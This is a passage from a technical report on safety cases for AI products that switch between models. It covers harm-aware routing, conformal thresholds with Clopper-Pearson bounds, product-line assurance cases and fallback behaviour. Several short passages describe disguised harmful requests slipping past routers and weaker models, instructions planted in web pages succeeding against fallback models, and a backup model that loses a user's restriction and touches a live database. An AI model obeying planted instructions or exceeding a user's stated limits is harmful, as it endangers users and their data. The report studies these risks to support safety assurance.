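The predictions did contain some information. Given one request that a model answered harmfully and one that it didn't, the predictor ranked them correctly about 65 per cent of the time on unseen categories, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a random split, it ranked them correctly 86 per cent of the time. The router did switch between models on that split, in 59 to 100 per cent of draws depending on the size of the pool, and on average it beat even the model chosen in hindsight. Routing for safety can therefore work when new requests resemble old ones, but the most worrying requests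 may not resemble them.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar result for accuracy. On unfamiliar requests, none of the routers in its main comparison beat the best single model.

If a router nearly always picks one model, the operator could remove the router and write the safety case for that model alone. Fewer models could then answer, and the operator would not have to show that the router works as intended. But the model with the lowest harm rate can refuse too many harmless requests. In the 44-model pool, that model refused them at 1.62 times the median rate, which a test that counts only harmful answers would not show.

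### A threshold for using the cheaper model

Many operators want a router mainly to save money, so they need to know how often they can use the cheaper model without making the answers worse. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, proposes a gate that determines this with a stated level of confidence. Conformal methods are statistical methods that use a set of labelled examples to calibrate a decision.

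The developer first picks a limit on violations, such as 5 per cent, and a confidence level, such as 95 per cent. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run both models on questions with known answers. A question counts as a violation if the cheap model gets it wrong and the expensive one gets it right.
2. Convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a simple classifier to predict whether the cheap model is safe to use. The classifier gives each question a score between 0 and 1.
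3. Take a separate calibration set. For each possible threshold, count the questions that score at least that high and the violations among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true violation rate at each threshold, and choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, send everything to the expensive model.

The gate looks only at the question, so the operator doesn't pay for an answer from the cheap model and then discard it.

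### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The fourth step uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose *n* calibration questions pass the threshold and *k* of them are violations. The observed rate is *k*/*n*, but the true rate could be higher and the developer could have been lucky. The upper bound *U* is the rate at which a result this good would have only a small probability *δ*:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^{i} (1-U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

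The left side is the probability of *k* or fewer violations in *n* independent trials if each trial has probability *U* of a violation. If the true rate were above *U*, so few violations would be even less likely. The developer can therefore state that the rate is at most *U* with confidence 1 − *δ*.

With no violations, the formula reduces to $(1-U)^n = \delta$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, the developer needs $0.95^n \le 0.05$. Since $0.95^{58} \approx 0.051$ and $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, the smallest sample is 59 questions. One violation raises the minimum to 93, and two raise it to 124.

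In this invented example, the limit is 5 per cent and the confidence level is 95 per cent.

| Threshold | Questions that pass | Violations | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59 | 0 | 0% | 4.95% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 15 | 3.75% | 5.7% |

The gate would use 0.8, the lowest threshold with a bound under 5 per cent. A developer who looked only at the observed rates would choose 0.7 and send twice as many questions to the cheap model. The true violation rate at 0.7 might be under 5 per cent, but 15 violations in 400 are too many to support that claim at 95 per cent confidence.

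In DSC's small safety test, the matrix factorization router sent two of 50 harmful requests to GPT-4o. The same bound puts the share it would send there at no more than about 12 per cent. If the 50 are a fair sample of such requests, they are enough to show that this router does much worse than a coin toss, but too few to show that another router gets 99 per cent right.

When a developer tries many thresholds, one may pass by luck. Uddin and Bauer search upwards from the lowest threshold and assume that violations become rarer as the threshold rises. This held for 99.3 per cent of steps on one test and 99.8 per cent on the other. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter order. It starts from a planned threshold, works down and stops at the first failure, so a lucky pass further down doesn't count.

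A gate that meets the error limit can also fail certification if it is tested on too few examples. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate is 5 per cent and the limit is 10 per cent, the developer needs 179 examples for an 80 per cent chance of passing at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were 9 per cent, the developer would need more than 5,000. Developers therefore need either a gate with an error rate well below the limit or a lot of labelled data.

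Skipping the bound is risky even when nothing about the requests changes. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly chose the cheapest router that met two requirements on an audit sample, a limit on wrong answers and a minimum share of requests answered. On new requests from the same source, 32 per cent of these routers failed at least one requirement. The cheapest router to pass has often passed narrowly or because of a lucky sample. More than half of the failures involved only the requirement to answer enough requests. When Hu and colleagues required a safety margin of ten percentage points, failures fell to 1.8 per cent. A formal statistical test reduced them to 0.1 per cent, but a router was approved in only 78 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent without the test.

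### What counts as a violation

Uddin and Bauer tested their gate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They used two models from 2023. The cheap one was Mixtral-8x7B, and the expensive one was a version of GPT-4 that cost 24.5 times as much per question. The limits were 30 per cent for GSM8K and 20 per cent for MMLU, with 90 per cent confidence. The table compares the gate with a threshold based only on the observed rate.

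| Test | Method | Sent to cheap model | Violations | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (limit 30%) | Upper bound | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K (limit 30%) | Observed rate | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU (limit 20%) | Upper bound | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU (limit 20%) | Observed rate | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

Only the observed-rate method on GSM8K went over its limit. This is weak evidence for using the bound, because it comes from a single split of the data. The observed-rate method sent about 670 test questions to the cheap model and the gate sent about 410, so chance could move either result by roughly two points. The mathematics behind the bound is a better reason to use it.

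The paper's title includes the phrase "safety guarantees", but a violation here is a wrong answer to a mathematics or exam question, so neither test measures whether a model helps with something dangerous. A developer could apply the same procedure to harmful answers by changing the labels, but would have to be careful about cases where both models fail. Uddin and Bauer don't count these as violations, which makes sense for saving money, since the expensive model would have done no better. Suppose the cheap model answers 100 requests and gives four dangerous answers, and the expensive model would also have given dangerous answers to three of those four requests. Under their definition there is one violation, but a safety case should count all four because the public would still get four dangerous answers.

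Limits on harm are also much stricter than 20 or 30 per cent, and a gate may not be good enough to meet them. Uddin and Bauer give a quick check. If *π* is the share of requests that are safe to send to the cheap model and *α* is the limit, the gate must let safe requests through at a rate at least *C* times the rate for unsafe ones, where

$$C = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

On GSM8K, *C* is only 1.28, but if a cheap model answered 2 per cent of requests harmfully and the limit were 0.1 per cent, *C* would be about 20. The developer would also need about 3,000 clean results, as in the earlier check for misrouted requests. The GSM8K gate was little better than guessing at telling safe questions from unsafe ones, so a gate for serious harm would have to be far more accurate.

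The guarantee also limits only the average violation rate across everything the gate sends to the cheap model. That average could stay under the limit even if violations were common in one subject, as long as they were rare in the others.

### When the requests change

A conformal guarantee holds only if the new requests resemble the calibration set. The two must be exchangeable, which means roughly that the order in which the requests arrived carries no information.

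A change in the mix of requests is enough to break this. Suppose the cheap model has a violation rate of 1 per cent on billing questions and 20 per cent on medical ones, and that 90 per cent of the calibration requests it receives are about billing and the rest are medical. If the product becomes popular with patients and the mix shifts to half billing and half medical, the overall violation rate rises from 2.9 to 10.5 per cent, even though the models, the gate and the threshold haven't changed.

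Researchers have measured such failures in routing and in related systems that decide whether to answer at all. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) studied routers that call several models with a guarantee that at least one will usually be right. When a threshold calibrated on one set of questions was used on another, the real risk rose for every method. Recalibrating on the new questions restored the guarantee each time. The study also found that the order in which the router tries the models can often carry over to related questions, so the developer may not have to rebuild everything.

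A limit on a model's error rate can fail when the prompt template changes, even if the users stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers only when it is confident enough, with a limit of 10 per cent on its errors. A new prompt template that asked for reasoning raised the error rate to 20.3 per cent, while a formally worded template left it at 7.8 per cent. Recalibrating the confidence threshold for the reasoning template took only a few hundred labelled examples and brought the rate down to 6.7 per cent. An operator who rewrites a system prompt should therefore check the threshold again, even if the edit looks harmless.

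Recalibration can't always help. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset failed to keep risk within the limit on another in 14 of 16 runs. The average risk on the new data was 40 to 84 per cent and the limit was 10 per cent, so a system could meet the limit only by declining almost everything. A router in that position would have to send nearly all requests to the expensive model, which would work only if that model were good enough.

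Smaller changes do less damage. *LLM Router* (2026) uses humanities and social science questions to compare routers trained on science and engineering questions with routers trained on a full mix. The narrower training lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 5.7 percentage points. The router that scored highest after training on the full mix, at 91.3 per cent, lost the most, so a developer who picked a router by its score on familiar questions could have chosen the one that loses the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Yet many studies test routers only on familiar data, according to *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026).

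Recalibration has a further weakness for dangerous requests, because somebody must first notice the new kind of request and collect labelled examples of it. Until then the old threshold stays in use, and its stated confidence is no longer valid for those requests.

### Testing the router with its models

The DSC benchmark, *False Floors* and the conformal gate show that a router needs its own safety tests, because tests of the individual models would not reveal how the router can fail. It can send harmful requests to the wrong model even when the right one would have refused them all. It may do no better than a fixed choice of model, and a limit that it meets on familiar requests may not hold for new ones.

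But testing the router alone isn't enough either. Suppose an operator sends 59 harmful requests through a router and all of them reach the strong model. The operator can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such requests go to the weak model. Separate tests show that the weak model answers 2 per cent of harmful requests dangerously. These figures alone don't justify the claim that the weak model adds only 0.1 per cent (5 per cent of 2 per cent) to the product's harm rate.

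That would be right only if the router's mistakes were unrelated to the weak model's. But the same request may fool both, like the disguised requests in the GPT-5 example. In the worst case, the weak model adds the full 2 per cent and the router test contributes nothing to the claim. With a weak model like Mistral, which complied with everything, the 5 per cent limit comes entirely from the router.

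The operator can settle the matter by running harmful requests through the whole system and recording both the route and the answer. The requests should include categories not used to train or tune the router. For comparison, the operator should run the same requests on one fixed model, chosen beforehand, and on a random choice between the models. Bhatti and Vaddina also recommend publishing the result for each request so that others can repeat the comparison with a different baseline.

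The operator should report the harm rate with an upper bound and repeat the test after any change to the threshold, prompt or list of models. If the router does no better than the fixed model on unseen categories, its savings have to justify the extra configurations that the safety case must cover.

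## Assurance cases for product families: one argument for many configurations

An operator could test each of the example assistant's ten configurations separately, but truck makers have far too many variants for that. *Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2019) describes the fuel gauge in vehicles made by the Swedish company Scania. If the gauge shows more fuel than is in the tank, the driver may run out in traffic. The engine then stops and the power steering fails, which is dangerous in a heavy vehicle. The tanks, sensors and control units differ between vehicles, and diesel vehicles use a different control unit from the others to estimate the fuel level. Scania describes its vehicles with more than 40,000 yes-or-no options.

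With *n* independent options there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 options give more than a million. Rules about which options go together exclude many of these, but product lines often still have hundreds of thousands of valid configurations. Nobody could build and test every one, and writing a safety case for each would take far too much manual work. Nešić and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where manufacturers offer so few configurations that they can write a case for each.

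*Product-line assurance cases from contract-based design* (Gallina, Nešić and Nyberg, 2021) traces the difficulty to the usual methods' assumption that engineers can create arguments and evidence separately for each variant. *Continuous Deployment for Dependable Systems with Continuous Assurance Cases* (Borg, Blom and colleagues, 2019) proposes updating and reassessing the case as part of product development, because a traditional case is hard to maintain with many variants and frequent new versions. A hosted AI product has few variants compared with a truck maker's product line, but they can change much more often.

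### Feature models and presence conditions

Engineers describe a product family with a *feature model*, which lists the optional and required features and the rules for combining them. A configuration is a set of chosen features, and it is valid if it obeys all the rules.

*PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The pumps have six optional features: hardware monitoring, a visual display, support for several drugs, a check of which drug is loaded, programmable infusion, and a check of the infusion rate. A pump that supports several drugs must check which one is loaded, and a pump with programmable infusion must check the rate. Without these two rules, the six options would allow 64 combinations. Each rule excludes one of the four combinations of the two options it covers, which leaves 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 valid pumps.

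A *presence condition* defines the variants in which an element applies. The element can be a line of code, a part of the design or a part of the safety argument. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik, 2021) gives the example of a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane. The warning can be a sound, a visual signal or both. An element with the presence condition "Visual" is left out of the safety case for a car that has only the sound warning.

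Engineers could instead write a separate argument for each feature and then combine them, an approach Ibrahim Habli explored in 2009. Murphy and colleagues object that engineers would have to find every way features can interfere with one another, or accept that they may have missed some. In an AI assistant, for example, a filter might work well on vendor A's answers but badly on vendor B's, and this problem could be missing from both the argument about the filter and the argument about vendor B.

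### One case with the variation built in

PLACIDUS is a method for writing one assurance case for a product family, from which engineers can derive the case for any variant. It depends on *lifting*, redefining an analysis of one product so that it works on the whole family at once.

Let *x* be a description of the family and *c* a valid configuration. Engineers get the description of one product, written $x|_c$, by deleting everything in *x* whose presence condition *c* doesn't satisfy. If *f* is the ordinary analysis and $f^{\uparrow}$ the lifted one, then every valid configuration must satisfy

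$$f^{\uparrow}(x)|_c = f(x|_c).$$

In other words, analysing the family and then looking up one variant must give the same result as analysing that variant alone.

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give the full mathematics. A typical claim in the family's case has three parts: a model *M* of the family, a property *P* that the products should have, and a presence condition *φ*. Let *Φ* be the feature model, and write $c \models \varphi$ when configuration *c* satisfies *φ*. The claim is true of the family if *P* holds in every valid configuration where the claim applies:

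$$\mathrm{Inv}(P, M, \varphi):\quad \text{for every } c, \text{ if } c \models \Phi \text{ and } c \models \varphi, \text{ then } P(M|_c).$$

This is *configuration invariance*.

A case for a single product is supported if every claim at the bottom has adequate evidence and every group of subclaims implies the claim above it. For a family, both conditions become stricter:

- The evidence for a claim must establish it in every valid configuration that satisfies its presence condition. Evidence from one typical variant isn't enough.
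- In every configuration where a claim applies, the subclaims that also apply there must together imply it. If a claim has no subclaims left in some configuration, the case fails.

Some claims don't depend on the configuration, such as a claim that a checking tool works correctly. Engineers need evidence for those only once.

The case must also be well formed, which means that a subclaim applies only where the claim above it does. For a well-formed case *A* whose top claim has the presence condition $\varphi_A$, Murphy and colleagues prove that

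$$\mathrm{Supp}^{\uparrow}(A) \iff \mathrm{Supp}(A|_c) \text{ for every } c \text{ with } c \models \Phi \text{ and } c \models \varphi_A.$$

The left side means that the family's case meets the stricter conditions, and $\mathrm{Supp}(A|_c)$ means that the case derived for configuration *c* is supported. A reviewer who has accepted the family's case therefore doesn't need to review the derived ones. The converse also holds, so a single unsupported variant makes the family's case fail. But the theorem doesn't reduce what the evidence must show, so an engineer who has tested one pump still has to justify a claim about all 36.

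### What the researchers checked on the pumps

The top claim in the 2024 study was that once an alarm goes off, the pump gives no dose until someone disables the alarm. Murphy and colleagues first used a lifted search of the pumps' design to find each alarm and the variants that have it. The argument then had a subclaim for each alarm, with its own presence condition.

They then used a model checker, a program that examines every sequence of states a design can go through. For the alarm about an excessive dose rate, a single run found no violation in any pump that checks its infusion rate. Under the two rules, 24 of the 36 valid pumps do so, so this run replaced 24 separate ones.

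Murphy and colleagues verified the underlying theory in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof mechanically. They proved the link between the family's case and the derived cases, and that a valid argument template remains valid when correctly lifted. They did not use Lean to check the pumps or the modelling tool. The tool has no connection to Lean, so the researchers had to verify its argument templates by hand.

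The pump case is also only partial, and they designed it to demonstrate their own method. It lacks evidence for some claims, including that the formula they gave the model checker correctly expresses the safety requirement. They recommend a further trial with industry engineers, whose working practices may be harder to formalise.

### When the family changes

The 2025 paper adds a procedure for updating the case after a design change. For each part of the case, the procedure sorts the configurations into three groups: *reuse* if the old support still holds, *revise* if it doesn't, and *recheck* if the analysis can't determine whether it does. Each claim gets the worst result among the parts that support it, with *revise* as the worst and *recheck* next.

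Murphy and colleagues tried this on a version of the pump family with five optional features and 20 valid configurations. They added programmable infusion, with a new alarm for unsafe rates, and extended the visual display to show past infusions. Existing pumps without a display kept all their evidence. For existing pumps with a display, the model checker's result needed rechecking. Pumps with programmable infusion had no support yet, and the case needed a new claim about their alarm.

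They report 25 valid configurations after the change, but their printed feature model allows only 13 because it requires hardware monitoring in every pump. Making the monitoring optional would give 26. The discrepancy does little harm in a demonstration, but in a real safety case it could leave a variant that the argument doesn't cover, so engineers should have software count the configurations from the rules.

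The paper gives a pen-and-paper proof that the update procedure is correct. Shahin and colleagues had already used Lean to check a related procedure for tracing the effects of a change. In their lane-keeping example, some evidence applies to every car, but after a change to the visual warning, engineers need to recheck that evidence only for cars that have the warning.

### The example assistant as a product family

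The assistant can be described with five options. *Large* and *Small* are vendor A's two models, *B* is vendor B's model, *Host2* means that the second host answers, and *Filter* means that the filter has checked the answer. Suppose the operator adds a rule that vendor B's model may run only with the filter on. The feature model is then

$$\Phi = \text{ExactlyOne}(\text{Large}, \text{Small}, \text{B}) \wedge (\text{B} \Rightarrow \neg\text{Host2}) \wedge (\text{B} \Rightarrow \text{Filter}),$$

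where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "requires". The first two rules allow the original ten configurations. The third excludes configuration 10, in which vendor B's answer reaches the user unchecked, and leaves nine.

The top claim can be that the rate of seriously harmful answers stays below an agreed limit in every configuration. If that claim holds, the product's overall rate is also below the limit, because it is a traffic-weighted average of the configurations' rates. The operator doesn't have to predict how often each configuration will answer, which is very useful when outages determine the traffic. However, a backup that runs for one day a year has to meet the same limit as the main model.

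| Claim | Presence condition | Configurations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software delivers answers only from the nine permitted configurations | None (always applies) | 1–9 | One analysis of the operator's software |
| With the filter, the harm rate is below the limit | Filter | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Tests of the filter with each of the five endpoints |
| Without the filter, the large model's harm rate is below the limit | Large ∧ ¬Filter | 2, 4 | Tests at both hosts |
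| Without the filter, the small model's harm rate is below the limit | Small ∧ ¬Filter | 6, 8 | Tests at both hosts |

The first claim is the only one that a single piece of evidence can support for all nine configurations. The second must be true with all five endpoints to be configuration-invariant, even though it appears to be a single claim about the filter.

The formal method is good at finding gaps in such a table. If somebody deletes the rule that vendor B needs the filter, configuration 10 becomes valid again, but none of the three claims about harm rates applies to it. The family's case then fails even if vendor B's model is safe, because the argument doesn't show that it is. A logic solver can find this gap from the presence conditions alone, so nobody has to search a long document for it.

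Besides writing the rule down, the operator has to change the software so that, for vendor B's model, a late filter check produces an error instead of an unchecked answer. Users will then get no answer if vendor A is down and the filter is slow.

### Proofs about the gateway

Just as the pump must give no dose until somebody has disabled the alarm, the assistant must deliver no answer from vendor B until the filter has approved it. An operator could describe the gateway as a set of states, such as waiting for an endpoint, checking an answer and delivering it, with rules for moving between them. A model checker could then try every order in which time-outs, retries and outages might occur, including combinations too rare to appear in a test.

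PLACIDUS should transfer best to the gateway, because the operator can list the gateway's states and, if it wrote the software, inspect the code. The operator may also run the gateway with different settings for different customers, and one lifted analysis could cover all of them.

The proof would be about the operator's description of the gateway, so the safety case would also need evidence that the running software matches that description. LiteLLM's router would have passed a check of its configuration file even though it silently dropped settings that still appeared there. For example, the operator could delay the filter in a test system and confirm that no unchecked answer from vendor B gets through.

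### Why test results don't extend

The claims about harm rates are harder to lift. A model checker can cover 24 pumps in one run because they share most of their design, and the design records where they differ. The large model and vendor B's model have no such common description. Their weights are different, and the operator may not be able to see either set. Even with access to both, the operator could not use a model checker this way, because nobody has a description of a language model that is both small enough to search completely and accurate enough to predict the model's answers.

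The Scania method avoids testing every variant in a different way. Nešić and colleagues give each component a contract, with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, one contract assumes that the fuel estimate is updated every second and guarantees that the indicated volume is within 7 per cent of the actual volume. Engineers check that every component satisfies its contract. They also check that in every configuration where an assumption applies, another part of the system or its surroundings satisfies it. If both checks succeed, the whole fuel gauge works as required in every configuration.

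Nešić and colleagues estimate that automated techniques can produce at least half of the required evidence, mainly by checking presence conditions and matching assumptions with guarantees. The hardest part is showing that each basic component satisfies its contract. At Scania, most of the evidence for this would come from tests, and the paper recommends assessing how much confidence those tests justify.

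An operator of the AI assistant still has to test the components together, although Nešić and colleagues also conclude that contracts remove the need for such integration testing. A contract for the filter might guarantee that it blocks 99 per cent of harmful answers, but that percentage depends on how the answers are written. The contract's assumption would therefore have to describe precisely everything each model might write, which nobody can do.

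Combining test results across configurations also lowers confidence in the overall conclusion. The formal method treats evidence as either adequate for a claim or not, and the conclusion follows if every claim has adequate evidence. A test of a harm rate, however, gives only a level of confidence. As in the earlier calculation, 59 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a configuration's failure rate is below 5 per cent. If the operator relies on nine such results and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one is misleading is 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹).

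To be 95 per cent confident in all nine limits at once, the operator can divide the 5 per cent allowance for error equally among them. Each configuration then needs 102 tests without a failure instead of 59, which raises the total from 531 to 918. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the requirement rises from about 3,000 to about 5,200 tests per configuration. This much testing is feasible for nine configurations, but not for a truck maker's hundreds of thousands.

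### Options and components that another company controls

Scania decides which options its trucks have. An operator has less control if its feature model includes a name that another company can redirect to a different model, such as Anthropic's "default" fallback. The family's case could then cover a configuration that the operator has never seen. To prevent this, the operator can list specific models, with specific versions where the vendor allows it, and reject answers from any other model.

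Even a model with a fixed name can change. The update procedure of 2025 starts from a record of which variants have changed, and with that record it could save the operator a lot of work:

| Change | Evidence to reuse | Evidence to recheck or create |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor B updates its model | Configurations 1–8 | Configuration 9 |
| The operator updates the filter | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
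| The second host updates its software | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| The operator adds a model from vendor C, with the filter required | 1–9 | One new configuration, which starts with no support |

The table covers only the evidence about harm rates. Adding vendor C would also mean analysing the gateway again.

If vendor B updates its model without telling anyone, the operator will have no record of the change and will wrongly keep using the old evidence for configuration 9. The procedure can't detect this, so the safety case will still look fully supported until somebody notices the change. The operator could set an expiry date for every hosted model's test results and regularly compare new answers with stored ones. Running the statistical test by Gao and colleagues twice on fresh samples would reduce the chance of missing a typical change from about one in four to about one in 20, if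 the runs were independent.

### Switching during a conversation

A truck generally keeps the options it left the factory with, but the assistant can change configuration between answers. The product family's assurance case treats each configuration as a separate product. This works for claims about single answers, but it doesn't cover a conversation in which vendor B's model continues a plan that vendor A's model began.

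The operator could treat each sequence of configurations as a separate variant. With nine configurations, a three-turn conversation has 9³ = 729 possible sequences. A model checker could easily search them all for a fault in the gateway, but testing how the models behave in all of them would take about 100,000 conversations, even with a failure limit as loose as 5 per cent. It would be more practical to start a new conversation, without the earlier text, whenever the vendor changes. The user would have to explain the problem again, but the operator could then rely on tests in which each vendor's model handles the conversation from the start.

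## Comparing the cases: five ways to argue that every configuration is safe

Restarting a conversation whenever the vendor changes reduces the number of situations a safety case must cover. An operator's other options depend on what triggers a switch, who picks the substitute, and whether anyone can list every possible destination.

| Case | What triggers the switch | Who chooses the substitute | Does the user find out? | Is the reachable set closed and public? |
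|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's automatic switching, 2025–26 | The kind of request, signs of distress, usage limits | OpenAI | On asking, for sensitive conversations | Partly public, and OpenAI has changed it repeatedly |
| Fable's hidden limit, June 2026 | Requests for help developing frontier models | Anthropic, which weakened Fable instead of replacing it | Only from the system card | Public, but outsiders couldn't identify the weakened answers |
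| Fable in the API, named list | A classifier's decision | The developer, from Anthropic's permitted targets | If the application shows it | Yes, for the models |
| Fable in the API, default | A classifier's decision | Anthropic | If the application shows it | No, because Anthropic can change the default |
| Sonnet 4 misrouting, August 2025 | A routing fault | Nobody | No | Closed by design but not in practice |
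| Codex, February 2026 | A cybersecurity classifier | OpenAI | Only from detailed logs | OpenAI named GPT-5.2 in advance |
| Codex, mid-2026 | An extra safety check | OpenAI offers Luna and the user decides | Yes | OpenAI names Luna |
| One open-weight model, several hosts | Price or an outage | The operator or its gateway | Rarely, since the model's name may stay the same | Only if the operator limits the hosts |
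| GitLab's manual override | An engineer's decision during an outage | The engineer | If GitLab announces it | No, because the engineer can enter other models |

An operator that can list its configurations has five ways to argue that they are all safe. It can test each one, restrict the set, compare each substitute with an already assessed model, put a guard around all the models, or show that the untested configurations rarely answer. Each argument depends on a premise that fails in at least one of these cases.

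### Testing every configuration

Testing is the most direct argument. It requires a complete list of configurations, test requests that resemble real ones, and no changes to the configurations after testing. OpenAI came fairly close with GPT-5, since its system card gives safety results for nearly every model in the family. But those results don't cover conversations in which one model continues from another's answer.

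The cost depends on the limit. Suppose an operator wants 95 per cent confidence that a configuration's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, and sees no failures in *n* trials. The Clopper-Pearson bound then requires

$$0.999^{\,n} \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2,$$

so the smallest sample is 2,995 trials. For joint 95 per cent confidence in ten configurations, dividing the allowance for error as before leaves 0.5 per cent for each.

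| What the operator tests | Trials for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| Ten configurations, with joint confidence | 5,296 | 52,960 |
| All 1,000 three-turn sequences of the ten, with joint confidence | 9,899 | 9,899,000 |

Many companies can afford to run 52,960 trials if software can grade the answers, but a doctor who needs three minutes per answer would take about 2,650 hours to grade them.

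Even a very safe product would probably fail this test. If every configuration had a true failure rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in 52,960 trials would be about 0.5 per cent. The operator should therefore plan for a few failures. A configuration that fails once needs about 7,400 trials instead of 5,296.

The last row of the table shows that brute force is not feasible for conversations, even if every model receives the whole conversation. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, tested what happens when a backup model doesn't. They planted facts such as invented names early in a conversation, simulated a time-out, server error or rate limit at a chosen turn, and then asked about the facts. When their proxy sent the backup only the latest message, the backup almost never answered correctly. When the proxy sent the full history, the backup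 answered correctly in 99.2 per cent of 750 failovers.

Pandey and Singh present the first arrangement as standard among commercial gateways. But they also say LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the backup, and in OpenAI's usual format that request already contains the whole conversation. Both work for Metriqual, which runs a proxy that preserves the history. Their result is therefore better evidence of the effects of losing the history than of how often gateways lose it.

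The loss could still be dangerous. If a user's first message tells an agent never to touch the live database, a backup that receives only "now clean up the old tables" has no instruction to leave that database alone. The gateway would still record a successful response. An operator can check for this by running a few test conversations in which the user states a restriction early and the provider fails later.

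### Restricting the set and failing closed

An operator can make most of a thousand possible sequences impossible instead of testing them all. It lists the configurations for which it has evidence, and the software returns an error when none of them is available. This argument works only if the software enforces the list on every path to a model, and if returning an error in that product is less harmful than returning an answer from an unassessed configuration.

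Anthropic's API supports this approach well when developers name their own fallback models. According to Anthropic, the API publishes each model's permitted fallback targets in a machine-readable field. It also rejects a request if any model on the developer's list couldn't have handled it directly, so developers discover a mismatch before the first model answers rather than during an outage.

The developer's own code can still leave gaps. Anthropic advises developers to configure fallback on every request path, including retry handlers and background workers, because a shared setting can become outdated. An allow-list also needs to be kept current on every path, because a background worker with an old list can reach a model that the operator has since removed.

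The Sonnet 4 incident is a counterexample to this argument, because an allow-list of servers would have included both the ordinary and the long-context ones. Anthropic said in its postmortem, quoted by InfoQ (2025), that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That is a statement of intent, and a safety case also needs evidence of where requests actually went.

Refusals can also make a product look better than it is. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, compare two systems whose correct answers are worth $1 each. One completes 20 per cent of requests at a cost of one cent per request, and the other completes 90 per cent at ten cents. Dividing value by cost favours the system that completes few requests (20 against 9), while subtracting cost from value favours the one that completes most of them ($0.80 against $0.19 per request). An operator that fails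 closed should therefore report how many requests went unanswered alongside its harm rate.

### Comparing the substitute with an assessed model

The safety argument for Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus 4.8 is that Opus 4.8 can do less with a dangerous request than Fable can. A comparison like this works only if somebody has assessed the reference model and accepted its risk, and if the substitute is no worse on the hazard in question under the conditions in which it will answer.

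Lower capability is good evidence about misuse because a model can't give an attacker an exploit that it is unable to write. But the comparison can fail if the weaker model refuses less often. Let *a* be the chance that a model tries to help with a dangerous request, and *c* the chance that its attempt is good enough to be useful. The attacker then gets useful help at the rate

$$h = a \times c.$$

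If a strong model tries 2 per cent of the time and half of its attempts are useful, *h* is 1 per cent. A weaker model that always tries but succeeds only 5 per cent of the time has an *h* of 5 per cent, so it is five times as dangerous despite being a tenth as capable. Capability alone can show that the weaker model is safe, without evidence about refusals, only when its *c* is below the limit.

Lower capability usually increases the risk of accidents. A weaker model is more likely to misread a medical question or forget a restriction, which harms people who never wanted anything dangerous. When Codex moved users to GPT-5.2, they lost a model that OpenAI had trained not to delete their work.

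Capability is also a poor predictor of resistance to planted instructions. Developers train models specifically to distinguish a user's requests from commands hidden in a web page, and an older fallback model may have had less of that training. In some of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the successful attacks were concentrated in answers from the fallback models.

The operator therefore has to measure the models and compare them separately for each hazard. Comparing the GPT-5 models by size alone would have been misleading, because gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking in simulated network attacks. The comparison also doesn't cover a streamed fallback from Fable, because Opus 4.8 continues from text that a stronger model has already written.

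### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has a formal version of this argument. Its voluntary code for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

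1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that risk.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their tendencies or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

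The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out or have completed the full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the model, which the code presumes if the developer built it or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. The developer must add a safety margin where there is uncertainty.

A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause broad and gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it is in a good position to use the clause for Sonnet.

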